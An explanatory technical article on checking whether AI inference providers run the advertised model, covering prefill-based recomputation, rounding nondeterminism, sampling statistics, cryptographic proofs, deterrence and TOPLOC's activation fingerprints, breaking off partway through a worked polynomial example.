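# Verifying AI inference by recomputing a random sample: TOPLOC, DiFR and their limits

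## Checking a model's output by running it again

Inference means running a trained AI model to get output from it. Most people who use a large language model send their prompts to a company that has the chips to run it, and the text they get back doesn't show which model produced it or under what settings. The most direct way to find out is to run the model again on the same input and compare the results. Doing this for every request would be expensive, so in partial recomputation a checker reruns a small random sample of the outputs and draws a conclusion about the rest.

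A provider runs the model and makes claims about the run, and a verifier reruns the sample on a system it trusts. The provider may be a firm that sells access to an open-weight model (one whose weights, the numbers set in training, anyone can download), an anonymous machine in a distributed computing project, or an AI company whose own engineers want to know that their servers work as intended.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) defines the specification as everything the provider claims about the run: the model and its weights, the number format, the settings for choosing words and the random seed. It treats the check as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the specification and any mismatch with the verifier's own run, called the reference run, comes from harmless numerical differences; the alternative is that the provider changed something.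 To do the reference run, the verifier must have the weights, which is easy with an open model but requires the owner's cooperation with a closed one.

### What a provider might change

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a provider might be tempted to depart from the service it advertises, most of them for financial reasons. A provider can store the weights in fewer bits than it advertises (quantization), which saves memory and computation. It can prune weights or substitute a smaller model distilled from the original. It can also compress the KV cache, which stores intermediate values from earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them, and which takes up most of the memory in long conversations. Providers typically do not disclose how they compress it. Long prompts cost more to process, so a provider can shorten the customer's prompt.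 It can also add its own instructions for commercial or political purposes, or introduce a bias by fine-tuning the weights.

Providers' mistakes matter as much as cheating. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of vendors serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of how the model called software tools. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Anthropic had every reason to want the bug found, but it went undetected for weeks while the model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code.

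### How a language model produces text

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and the final list, which has 4,096 or more entries in a modern model, is called the last hidden state. One more multiplication turns this list into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary.

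Sampling then picks the next token. In the standard method the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / *T*),

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and *T* is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. As *T* approaches zero the model always emits the token with the highest score, which is greedy decoding. Many services also discard unlikely candidates before the draw: top-k sampling keeps the *k* best-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to *p*. A seed fixes the random numbers behind the draw, so that someone with the same seed and exactly the same logits would draw the same token. The new token joins the text and the whole procedure starts over for the next one.

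A provider runs the model in two modes, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because the model needs each token as input before it can produce the next. The mathematics is the same in both modes, but decode is slower per token because the chip must fetch all the weights from memory for each new token, which takes far longer than the arithmetic.

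Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip handling short texts. Let *N* be the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the bytes the chip can fetch per second and *C* the operations it can perform per second. Let *b* be the batch size, the number of requests that the chip decodes side by side. Then

chip time per token = max( *pN* / (*bB*), 2*N* / *C* ).

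The first term is for fetching the weights, which the *b* requests share. The second is for the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, which has to be done separately for each request.

A model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each might run on a chip that fetches 3 trillion bytes and performs 1,000 trillion operations a second (round figures, close to those of Nvidia's H100). Fetching the weights takes about 5.3 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. Decoding a lone request fetches the weights again for each token, so 1,000 tokens take about 5.3 seconds. Prefill on the same 1,000 tokens fetches the weights once and takes about 16 milliseconds, which is some 330 times faster. If 32 requests share each fetch during decoding, prefill is only about 10 times faster, and at a batch size near 330 the advantage disappears. Real services do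 not quite reach that point, because decoding also has to fetch a separate KV cache for each request.

### One pass instead of a thousand

Because the verifier already has the text, it can join the prompt and the answer into one sequence and run it through prefill. The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a single pass yields the last hidden state and the logits at every position, the same quantities that the provider computed step by step. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking decentralized inference, also uses prefill instead of repeating the step-by-step generation.

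Estimates of the speedup differ widely. Ong and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that validation is "up to 100×" faster than the original generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model that used TOPLOC in its training, repeats the figure. Karvonen and colleagues write that prefill often achieves 3 to 5 times the throughput of decode. Both Ong's and Karvonen's teams took their figures from earlier work instead of measuring them.

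The larger figure comes from *SARATHI* (Agrawal, Panwar and colleagues, 2023), which timed a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation chip. A decoded token took 200 times as long as a prefilled one at batch size 1, 100 times as long at 2 and 16.7 times as long at 18, the largest batch that fitted in memory at the text length tested. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) timed the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B in an 8-bit format on a newer Nvidia chip, and its measurements give ratios close to those on the A6000.

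| Source | Requests decoded together | Cost of a decoded token relative to a prefilled one |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1 | 200 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 2 | 100 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 18 | 16.7 |
| Solberg | 1 | about 350 |
| Solberg | 32 | about 17 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | "in practice" | 3–5 |

The "up to 100" figure applies to a provider that decodes one or two requests at a time. For a busy commercial service with large batches, 3 to 5 is plausible, and that is the better figure for budgeting an audit of a big provider.

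Even that may flatter the verifier, because a request has a prompt as well as an answer. The provider put the prompt through prefill once, and the verifier has to do it again without saving anything on that part. If the prompt has *P* tokens, the answer has *G*, and a decoded token costs *r* times as much as a prefilled one, the saving on the whole request is roughly

(*P* + *rG*) / (*P* + *G*).

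Solberg used prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 512, for which the formula gives a saving of about 40 times at batch size 1 and 2.8 times at batch size 32. With *r* = 4, the saving is only 1.3 times. At the same *r*, it rises to nearly 4 times for a short question with an answer of 10,000 tokens, a length common for models that reason at length. For long prompts on a busy service, then, most of the saving has to come from sampling. Rerunning one typical request in a hundred takes at most about one percent of the original computation, however small the advantage of prefill.

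### Why two honest runs disagree

A difference between the verifier's numbers and the provider's does not by itself prove a deviation, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

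A computer that rounds after each addition can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on which it adds first. Suppose it keeps three significant decimal digits. To compute (1000 + 4) + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1000 again. To compute 1000 + (4 + 4), it adds 8 to 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Both procedures are legitimate, but their results differ by one percent. The bf16 format, which many language models use, is about this coarse. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

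A language model adds up thousands of terms for each entry of each matrix product. The order of addition varies with the chip, its software version, the number of chips sharing the work, and the routine for attention (the step that mixes in earlier tokens). Ong and colleagues add that it also varies between prefill and decode. The verifier saves compute by using prefill on tokens that the provider generated with decode, so their results can differ even on identical machines.

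The order of the additions can also vary from one request to the next on a single server, because the batch size changes. A server groups requests as they arrive, and its software divides up the sums differently for small and large groups, so a customer's result depends on how many other people are using the service. Horace He gives this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He rejects the popular explanation that results vary because a graphics chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When he multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip, he got the same bits every time. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks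 a token passes through.

He also measured how these tiny differences affect a model's output. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time at temperature zero, where chance should play no part. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Two candidate tokens can have almost equal logits, and then a small rounding difference earlier in the calculation is enough to change which one ranks first. After that, the model is choosing each token based on different preceding text, so the responses continue to diverge.

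The most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times, so two of these runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. A verifier who regenerated answers and compared them word for word would constantly accuse honest providers. Prefill replay avoids the worst of this problem by feeding in the provider's own tokens and comparing position by position. Each comparison uses the same preceding text, so a flipped token at position 103 does not affect the comparison at position 104. The verifier must still decide how much benign noise, the small numerical differences between honest runs, to accept. Software that fixes the order of every sum, whatever the batch size, made all 1,000 of He's texts identical, but that guarantee holds only while both sides run the same software on the same type of chip.

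### Why cryptographic proofs have not taken over

Cryptographic proofs avoid both the noise and the need for the verifier to hold the weights. The provider attaches a proof that the output follows from a particular set of weights, and the verifier checks the proof without running the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else, so the weights can stay secret.

The obstacle has been computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to a run of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and another 803 seconds to prove it. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to validate the proof. That looks like a mistake, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reran zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight version and found that proving took 388.3 seconds and verification 2.36. TOPLOC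 and DiFR both also extrapolate to 2,000 tokens of output by counting the full time for each token, which gives 23 days for the commitments and 18 more for the 803-second step. Solberg's comparison of proving times per weight and token implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens together, which would make the estimate in days far too high.

The costs have since fallen. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents at public prices. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion weights, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100 and keeps the weights hidden. FlashProve does not check the sampling step or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable checks both, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a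 verifier could reconstruct a closed model's weights after roughly 19,000 of them. Each Sable proof of 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 MiB.

These systems also require the provider to serve a different model. The proofs need exact integer arithmetic, so Solberg converts the network into an integer version, and a proof applies only to answers from that version. On a standard text sample, the integer version's most likely next token matches that of the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics fall by at most 1.7 percentage points, which many customers would accept.

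A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers, so a provider that proved one reply in a hundred would add 40 to 50% to its computing time. Rerunning the same share of replies would add about 1% or less, and rerunning works on the floating-point models that companies already serve.

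## How a small random sample can vouch for all outputs

A verifier that reruns one reply in a hundred can use a short probability calculation to draw a conclusion about the other ninety-nine, but only if a few conditions hold, and these are sometimes hard to meet.

For each output the provider has a record: the prompt, the text it returned and the specification it claims to have followed. A record is false if the provider in fact did something else. Suppose a share *p* of all records is false. A record picked at random is then true with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *k* records independently, all of them are true with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

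1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the records are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, because the chance that they all miss is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. For small *p*, the number of checks needed for 95% is close to 3/*p*, so catching a provider that cheats a tenth as often takes about ten times as many checks. The last column of the table uses 3,200 checks, the sample size in an example from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026).

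| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance of a catch | Chance of a catch with 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 27% |
| one in a million | about 3 million | 0.3% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula because each random draw has probability *p* of picking a false record, whether the provider holds a thousand records or a billion. A verifier that never checks the same record twice does slightly better than the formula, because each true record it removes raises the share of false ones among the rest. If 1% of records are false, 299 checks catch at least one 97.2% of the time among 1,000 records, 95.3% among 10,000, and 95.0% among a billion. A small service therefore needs almost as many checks as an enormous one.

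This works when a fixed share of records is false, but not when a fixed number is. A provider that falsifies one output in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,200 checks, and a verifier making 3,200 checks a day would need about two and a half years to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider falsifies only one record, the chance of catching it is the share of records that the verifier reruns. Sampling is therefore good at detecting repeated problems, such as serving a cheaper or misconfigured model, but close to useless against a single act of sabotage.

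If 299 random checks find no false records, the verifier can say that a provider with 1% or more false records would have failed at least 95% of the time. The verifier cannot say that the provider is honest with 95% probability, because that also depends on how likely the provider was to cheat in the first place.

### Conditions for the formula to hold

The provider has to fix its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could serve everyone a cheaper model and run the advertised one afterwards, only for the requests in the sample. The usual remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same string. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes this for agreements between rival states. The provider keeps the data and sends the verifier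 only the hashes, and the verifier later asks for the data behind the hashes it chooses. A provider that cannot produce matching data fails the check. Customers already hold the text, so the provider cannot change it. But the provider must also fix in advance any extra evidence that it hands over only on request, such as activations or logits.

The provider must also be unable to predict the sample. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a scheme that checks selected layers of a model, points out that if the selection rule is fixed and known, a provider can make its change in a layer that the rule never selects. The scheme therefore draws fresh random numbers after the provider has published its commitment.

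When an auditor checks whole outputs, the provider may recognise the test. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have an auditor send requests as an ordinary user would, and assume that the provider cannot tell them from real traffic. That assumption can easily fail, because testers tend to send benchmark questions or set the temperature to zero to make replies easier to compare. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could run the right model at temperature zero and a degraded one at every other setting. The audited requests would then contain no false records, so even a larger sample would not reveal the degraded model. Sampling from real traffic after the fact avoids this problem.

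The list of records must also be complete, since the verifier cannot draw an output that the provider left off. A customer that samples its own traffic has a complete list of it, but learns nothing about how the provider treats anyone else. A regulator that wants to cover all of a data centre's activity needs an independent source for the list, such as devices that record network traffic. The provider could also pad the list with short, honest records. Adding one for each real record would halve the share of false records and double the number of checks the verifier needs. Drawing records in proportion to their length in tokens would remove most of this advantage, because effective padding would then take substantial computation.

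Finally, the draws have to be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 outputs come from 50 batches of 64, and the verifier reruns each batch whole. If false records are scattered at random through the traffic, the 96% in the table is correct. But suppose one server in a thousand runs the wrong model and falsifies every output in its batches. The verifier has then made only 50 independent draws, and its chance of catching the fault is 5%. A verifier who suspects faults confined to a few servers should take fewer outputs from each batch and spread them over more servers and more hours of the day.

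### When the test itself makes mistakes

So far every check has been infallible. Real tests miss some deviations, because a slightly altered model often produces nearly the same numbers as the original. Let *s* be the sensitivity, the share of false records that the test flags. A random check then catches a false record with probability *ps*, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *ps*)ᵏ.

Even a weak test can be useful if it is run enough times. Guo and colleagues consider a test that flags only 1% of false outputs and never flags an honest one. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, each random check has a 0.1% chance (*ps*) of flagging a false output, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

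This result depends on the test never flagging an honest output. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, which would be a respectable false positive rate for a single check. Over 299 checks of an honest provider, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 95%. The honest provider would fail as often as a provider with 1% false records would fail a perfect test, so rejecting a provider at the first flag is worthless at this error rate.

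One way to reduce false alarms is to require much stronger evidence before flagging an output. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 299 checks to 1%, the test can flag at most about one honest output in 30,000. The verifier would first have to establish that rate, which by the 3/*p* rule takes about 90,000 honest outputs with no flags. A stricter test also misses more real deviations.

The verifier can also count flags and raise an alarm only when the count reaches some threshold. If *f* is the false positive rate, an honest provider receives *kf* flags on average and a deviating one receives *k*[*f* + *p*(*s* − *f*)]. With *f* and *p* both at 1% and perfect sensitivity, 299 checks produce about 3 flags for the honest provider and 6 for the deviating one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 2,500 checks, the averages are about 25 and 50. An alarm set at 38 flags would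 then go off less than 1% of the time for the honest provider and about 96% of the time for the deviating one.

False positives raise the number of checks needed to catch a 1% deviation from 299 to about 2,500. For a 0.1% deviation, the same error rates raise it from 2,995 to about 166,000. When false records are much rarer than false positives, the number of checks grows with 1/*p*² instead of 1/*p*. For rare deviations, lowering the false positive rate helps more than enlarging the sample.

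Repeating the check on flagged outputs takes little compute, since an honest provider has only about three of them in 299. If the errors in the two checks were independent, both checks would wrongly flag the same honest output one time in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit would fall from 95% to 3%. But the errors are usually not independent, because the provider's text is the same both times and, as Horace He's experiments showed, a graphics chip that repeats the same calculation returns the same bits. To learn something new, the verifier has to change the conditions, for instance by using another type of chip or a different batch size. It can also draw more outputs from the server that produced the flagged one.

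Cankaya notes that even a confirmed mismatch could come from an attempt at evasion, a cosmic ray that flips a bit or a bug in the verifier's software. The checks deter nobody if a cheater can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating would soon end the agreement. The paper recommends that the two parties test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but it does not specify the procedure.

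### Judging outputs one at a time or in a pool

The arithmetic above applies to tests that can evaluate a single output. Other tests need more text than one output contains, so they average a score over many outputs and evaluate the pool as a whole. Token-DiFR, which uses only the text, needs thousands of pooled tokens to detect subtle changes.

Because a benchmark score is an average, a provider can hide a cheaper model by using it for only some queries. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of ways to detect model substitution, points out that substituting at random moves benchmark results closer to those of the advertised model. If the cheaper model scores ten points lower on a benchmark and answers a tenth of the questions, the overall score drops by only one point, which an auditor could easily put down to chance.

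The same dilution affects token scores. Suppose that deviating tokens score higher than honest ones by Δ on average. If a share *p* of the outputs deviates, the average of the pool moves by only *p*Δ. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens *n*, so to detect a shift a tenth as large, the verifier needs a hundred times as many tokens. For 1% false alarms and a 95% chance of detection,

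*n* ≈ [ (2.33 σ₀ + 1.64 σₚ) / (*p*Δ) ]²,

where σ₀ is the spread (standard deviation) of honest token scores and σₚ is the spread in the mixture. As *p* gets small, σₚ approaches σ₀ and *n* grows as 1/*p*². The calculation assumes that token scores are independent, that the verifier knows the honest average exactly, and that the average follows a bell curve.

Karvonen and colleagues report Token-DiFR scores for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Cutting the model's weights to 4 bits raises the average score from about 0.00 to 0.04 and the spread from 0.04 to 0.21. The figures below come from putting these rounded values into the formula, not from an experiment.

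| Share of outputs that deviate | Tokens needed in a pooled test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 120 |
| 10% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 175,000 |
| 0.1% | 16 million |

The first steps are smaller than a factor of 100 because deviating scores vary more than honest ones, and the last is a factor of about 91. At 500 tokens per output, 16 million tokens make 32,000 outputs, while a test that could reliably judge each output individually would need only 2,995. For larger shares, the formula underestimates the tokens needed because they are sampled as whole outputs. The 3,000 tokens needed when 10% of outputs deviate might come from only six outputs, and more than half the time none of the six would deviate. The pool therefore always needs at least as many outputs as the first table gives.

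A verifier can reduce the dilution by giving extreme scores more weight than an average does. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this for whole replies. The auditor runs each reply through the claimed model and measures how surprising the text is under that model. Because an honest provider may not disclose its sampling settings, the auditor then picks the one temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The alarm threshold comes from running the same procedure on honest replies generated under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

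The company tried this on services that offered two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst on an older Qwen release of the same size, served from the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, it never caught this substitute when 10% of requests went to it, and caught it only 7% of the time when 25% did.

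The company adapted two earlier methods that compare the overall distribution of replies, and calibrated them on the same range of honest configurations. Neither detected anything when 10% of replies were substituted. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the source of one of these methods, summarised the method's performance as an average over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. That average gives equal weight to a provider that swaps 10% of its replies and one that swaps 90%, although the first is much harder to catch.

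### Deterrence

A verifier can deter cheating without catching every instance if the penalty is large enough. A provider that weighs gains against losses will stay honest when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain by cheating.

Aumann and Lindell (2010) applied this idea to cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules or for attackers who will do anything. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but not to get caught. Aumann and Lindell call a protocol secure against such an adversary with deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt at cheating with probability at least ε, so some attempts may still succeed.

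Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than this, because the chance of detection depends on how much the provider cheats. Suppose a provider serves a billion outputs and saves a tenth of a cent on each one it degrades, or $1 million if it degrades them all. The verifier checks 3,200 of them at random and makes no errors, and the penalty for cheating is also $1 million. If the provider degrades one output in 100,000, it saves $10 but runs a 3% risk of the penalty, for an expected loss of about $31,000. As the provider degrades more outputs, the chance of detection rises steeply at first and then levels off, while the savings rise in proportion. A penalty large enough to deter cheating on every output is therefore more than enough to deter cheating on a few.

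Although total traffic drops out of the detection formula, the penalty must grow in proportion to it. A provider with ten times the traffic can save ten times as much by cheating, so its penalty must be ten times as large.

The reasoning fails when a single false output is valuable in itself, for instance because it introduces a security hole into a customer's software. With 3,200 checks among a billion outputs, the chance of catching that output is about three in a million, so the penalty would have to be more than 300,000 times the gain to deter it. Heavy penalties also make false alarms more harmful, so a verifier that relies on them must first lower its false positive rate.

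### What the checks would cost

Cankaya estimates the computation for a sample of 3,200 outputs, using usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. The average request there in late 2025 had a prompt of about 5,400 tokens and a reply of 600. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, at two operations per weight, rerunning the sample takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

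A modern AI chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second could do this in a little over an hour at full speed. OpenRouter handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, which takes 4 × 10²³ operations at the same model size. The checks equal about one part in 100,000 of that day's computation. Checking 32,000 outputs of 100,000 tokens each would raise the share to 0.16%.

The model's size cancels out of these ratios, so they hold for small models too. But OpenRouter's traffic is spread over many providers, and a sample drawn from all of them together provides little information about any one. To get the same assurance about each provider, a verifier would need 3,200 checks per provider. For a provider with a thousandth of OpenRouter's traffic, those checks would add only about 1% to that provider's computation for the day.

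Cankaya proposes doing the reruns on ordinary processors, with software that imitates an AI chip's rounding. This would take an estimated 3 high-end server processors for the basic sample and about 275 for the demanding case, and at least ten times as many once the extra work of imitation is included. The figure of 275 appears too low because it is based on peak processor speed, while the figure of 3 is based on 60% of peak. At 60%, the demanding case needs about 460. Multiplying by ten for the imitation gives a range of roughly 30 to 4,600 processors, whereas the paper's main text gives "tens to hundreds".

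### Sampling inside a single computation

A verifier can also sample within an output by checking a few of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computed to produce it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes such a scheme. A trusted party publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The provider runs the model, records every activation and commits to the whole record with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets the provider later reveal one entry and prove that it was in the original record. The verifier picks a random entry in the model's final layer. The provider reveals that entry along with the weights and activations used to compute it, and the verifier redoes the calculation. The verifier then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

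The path has to run through all the layers because two related models often compute nearly the same values in their early layers and diverge only later. A check of one random entry would often land in an early layer and pass even if the provider had run the wrong model.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its record, and the verifier takes 12.4 milliseconds to check a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. Unlike a full rerun, this check does not require the verifier to hold the weights or own a chip that can run the model. But the provider has to reveal some weights and activations with each check, so the current scheme does not keep a closed model secret.

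This check is weak against a cheater that concentrates its changes. If the cheater alters a single entry in a layer of *N* entries, one random path misses the change with probability 1 − 1/*N*. In a layer 4,096 entries wide, one path catches the change at most 0.024% of the time, so the sensitivity *s* of a one-path check can be as low as 1/4,096. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 12,300 paths. If a provider tampers in this way with 10% of its outputs, the verifier has to check about 123,000 outputs with one path each for the same chance of detection, compared with 29 full reruns under a perfect test.

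The scheme is much better at detecting a provider that runs a different model, because that changes entries nearly everywhere. On 25 test sequences, the chat version of Llama-2-7B and its base version differed measurably along the sampled paths. The paper's attempts to forge a matching record for Llama-2-7B also failed, over about 3.5 million path checks. However, the paper leaves protection against arbitrary tampering with a language model as an open problem.

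Other schemes sample larger pieces. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the record of a computation into blocks and lets the client check a random share of them. If the provider has tampered with one block and the client checks 5% of them, the client has a 5% chance of catching it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) always proves the chunks at the input and the output and samples the ones in between. If the verifier asks for every chunk, the check covers the whole computation, but it still does not show how much physical computing the provider did.

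*Seal, Then Sample* also tries an older randomized technique called Freivalds' check. To test whether a matrix *Y* is the product of *W* and *X*, the verifier multiplies both sides by the same random vector and compares the results, which takes far less computation than redoing the full product. Unlike sampling, the comparison involves every entry of *Y*, so in exact arithmetic even a single wrong entry almost always shows up. However, the verifier needs the weights in *W* or some proof about them, and with floating-point numbers it must again decide how much rounding error to allow. The project so far uses the check only as a separate diagnostic, not yet as part of its audits of language models.

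## TOPLOC: a fingerprint made from the largest activations

A verifier that reruns a reply through prefill gets the last hidden state at every position. It could compare these states number by number with a copy saved by the provider, but full copies take too much space. Ong and colleagues calculate that the last hidden states for 100,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens from Llama 3.1 70B would fill 6.7 terabytes.

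A cryptographic hash of the activations would be tiny, but it changes completely when a single bit of its input changes, so almost every honest run would fail the comparison. Ong and colleagues raise this objection to VeriSplit, an earlier scheme that hashes part of the activations. SVIP, another earlier scheme, trains a small extra model to turn activations into a checkable summary. A trusted third party has to do the training, and the check relies on a secret that a provider could learn by posing as a customer.

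TOPLOC instead stores a fingerprint, a short summary of the activations that the verifier can compare approximately. Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect, a company that trains and runs AI models on computers at many sites, posted a preprint in January 2025 and published a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, that July. In the ICML abstract, they replaced the preprint's claim of a 100-fold speedup with "significantly faster".

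### Why large values survive rounding

TOPLOC keeps only the largest activations because rounding disturbs them least. A bf16 number consists of a sign bit, eight bits for an exponent *e* and seven bits for a mantissa *m* between 0 and 127. Its value is

±2ᵉ × (1 + *m*/128).

The exponent of a bf16 number gives a power of two, and the mantissa gives the number's position between that power and the next. Neighbouring numbers are 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, and 1 apart between 128 and 256. This gap is always between 0.4% and 0.8% of the number.

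Each layer of a language model adds corrections to a running list of numbers, once after attention and once after a further set of matrix multiplications. A rounding difference in a correction can change a small sum substantially but disappear in a large one. Suppose an entry is 100, and the correction comes out as −99.5 on one chip and −100 on another, a difference of one rounding step. The first chip gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. If the corrections were +99.5 and +100 instead, the exact sums would be 199.5 and 200, but both chips would store 200, because bf16 has no number between 199 and 200 and rounds this tie to 200.

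The first case is catastrophic cancellation, in which two large numbers nearly cancel and what remains is mostly their rounding error. Ong and colleagues trace most of the errors in bf16 language models to exact zeros that cancellation produces in one run but not in another.

The TOPLOC paper tested the idea on 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the exponents of the 2,048th generated token's activations between runs. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

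| Largest entries compared, out of 4,096 | Exponents that differ | Exponents off by 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 512 | 2.1% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1.2% | 2 |
| 2,048 | 2.4% | 6 |
| 4,096 | 8.5% | 16,071 |

Nearly all the huge deviations are in the smaller half of the entries. They are consistent with stray zeros, since bf16 stores zero with exponent code 0 and 0.5 with exponent code 126. The largest 128 entries have a much lower error rate than the full set, though the rate does not rise steadily with the number of entries.

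Even among those 128, some exponents differ, and 1,290 of the 1,307 mismatches are off by exactly one. Such a mismatch can be harmless, because two honest runs can produce values that differ by only 0.4% but fall on either side of a power of two. For example, the bf16 number just below 2 is 1.992, with exponent 0 and mantissa 127, while 2 has exponent 1 and mantissa 0. TOPLOC therefore tolerates some exponent mismatches and compares mantissas only where the exponents agree.

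### Building the fingerprint

The provider makes one fingerprint for the prompt and another for every 32 tokens it generates. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last hidden states of 32 tokens form a block of 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values. The provider numbers the positions in the block and picks the 128 values with the largest magnitude. Some tokens may contribute many of these values and others none.

The provider could list the 128 positions with their values. Ong and colleagues allow four bytes for each position, enough for a block of 4 billion entries, and two bytes for each value. The list would take 768 bytes, two-thirds of it for the positions. TOPLOC avoids storing the positions by finding a polynomial that gives the matching value when the verifier plugs in a position from the list. For any *k* points with different *x* values, exactly one polynomial of degree *k* − 1 or less passes through all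 of them, and *k* coefficients describe it.

Interpolating with ordinary decimal numbers would introduce new rounding errors, so TOPLOC uses whole numbers modulo *m*, keeping only the remainder after division by *m*. Positions can be larger than *m*, so the provider also replaces each position with its remainder. The chosen positions must all have different remainders, because the polynomial cannot return two different values for the same input. The provider therefore has to search for a modulus that keeps them distinct, called an injective modulus.

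A small example shows the procedure. Suppose the provider keeps three entries, at positions 5, 12 and 20, with values 3, 7 and 2. A modulus of 7 would fail because 5 and 12 both leave a remainder of 5, and a modulus of 8 would fail because 12 and 20 both leave 4. With a modulus of 11 the remainders are 5, 1 and 9, so the polynomial *P*(*x*) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² must satisfy

*a* + *b* + *c* ≡ 7, *a* + 5*b* + 3*c* ≡ 3, *a* + 9*b* + 4*c* ≡ 2 (mod 11),

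where 3 and 4 are the remainders of 5² = 25 and 9² = 81. Subtracting the first equation from the others leaves 4*b* + 2*c* ≡ 7 and 8*b* + 3*c* ≡ 6. Doubling the first of these and subtracting the second gives *c* ≡ 8, and then *b* ≡ 6 and *a* ≡ 4. The polynomial is

*P*(*x*) = 4 + 6*x* + 8*x*².

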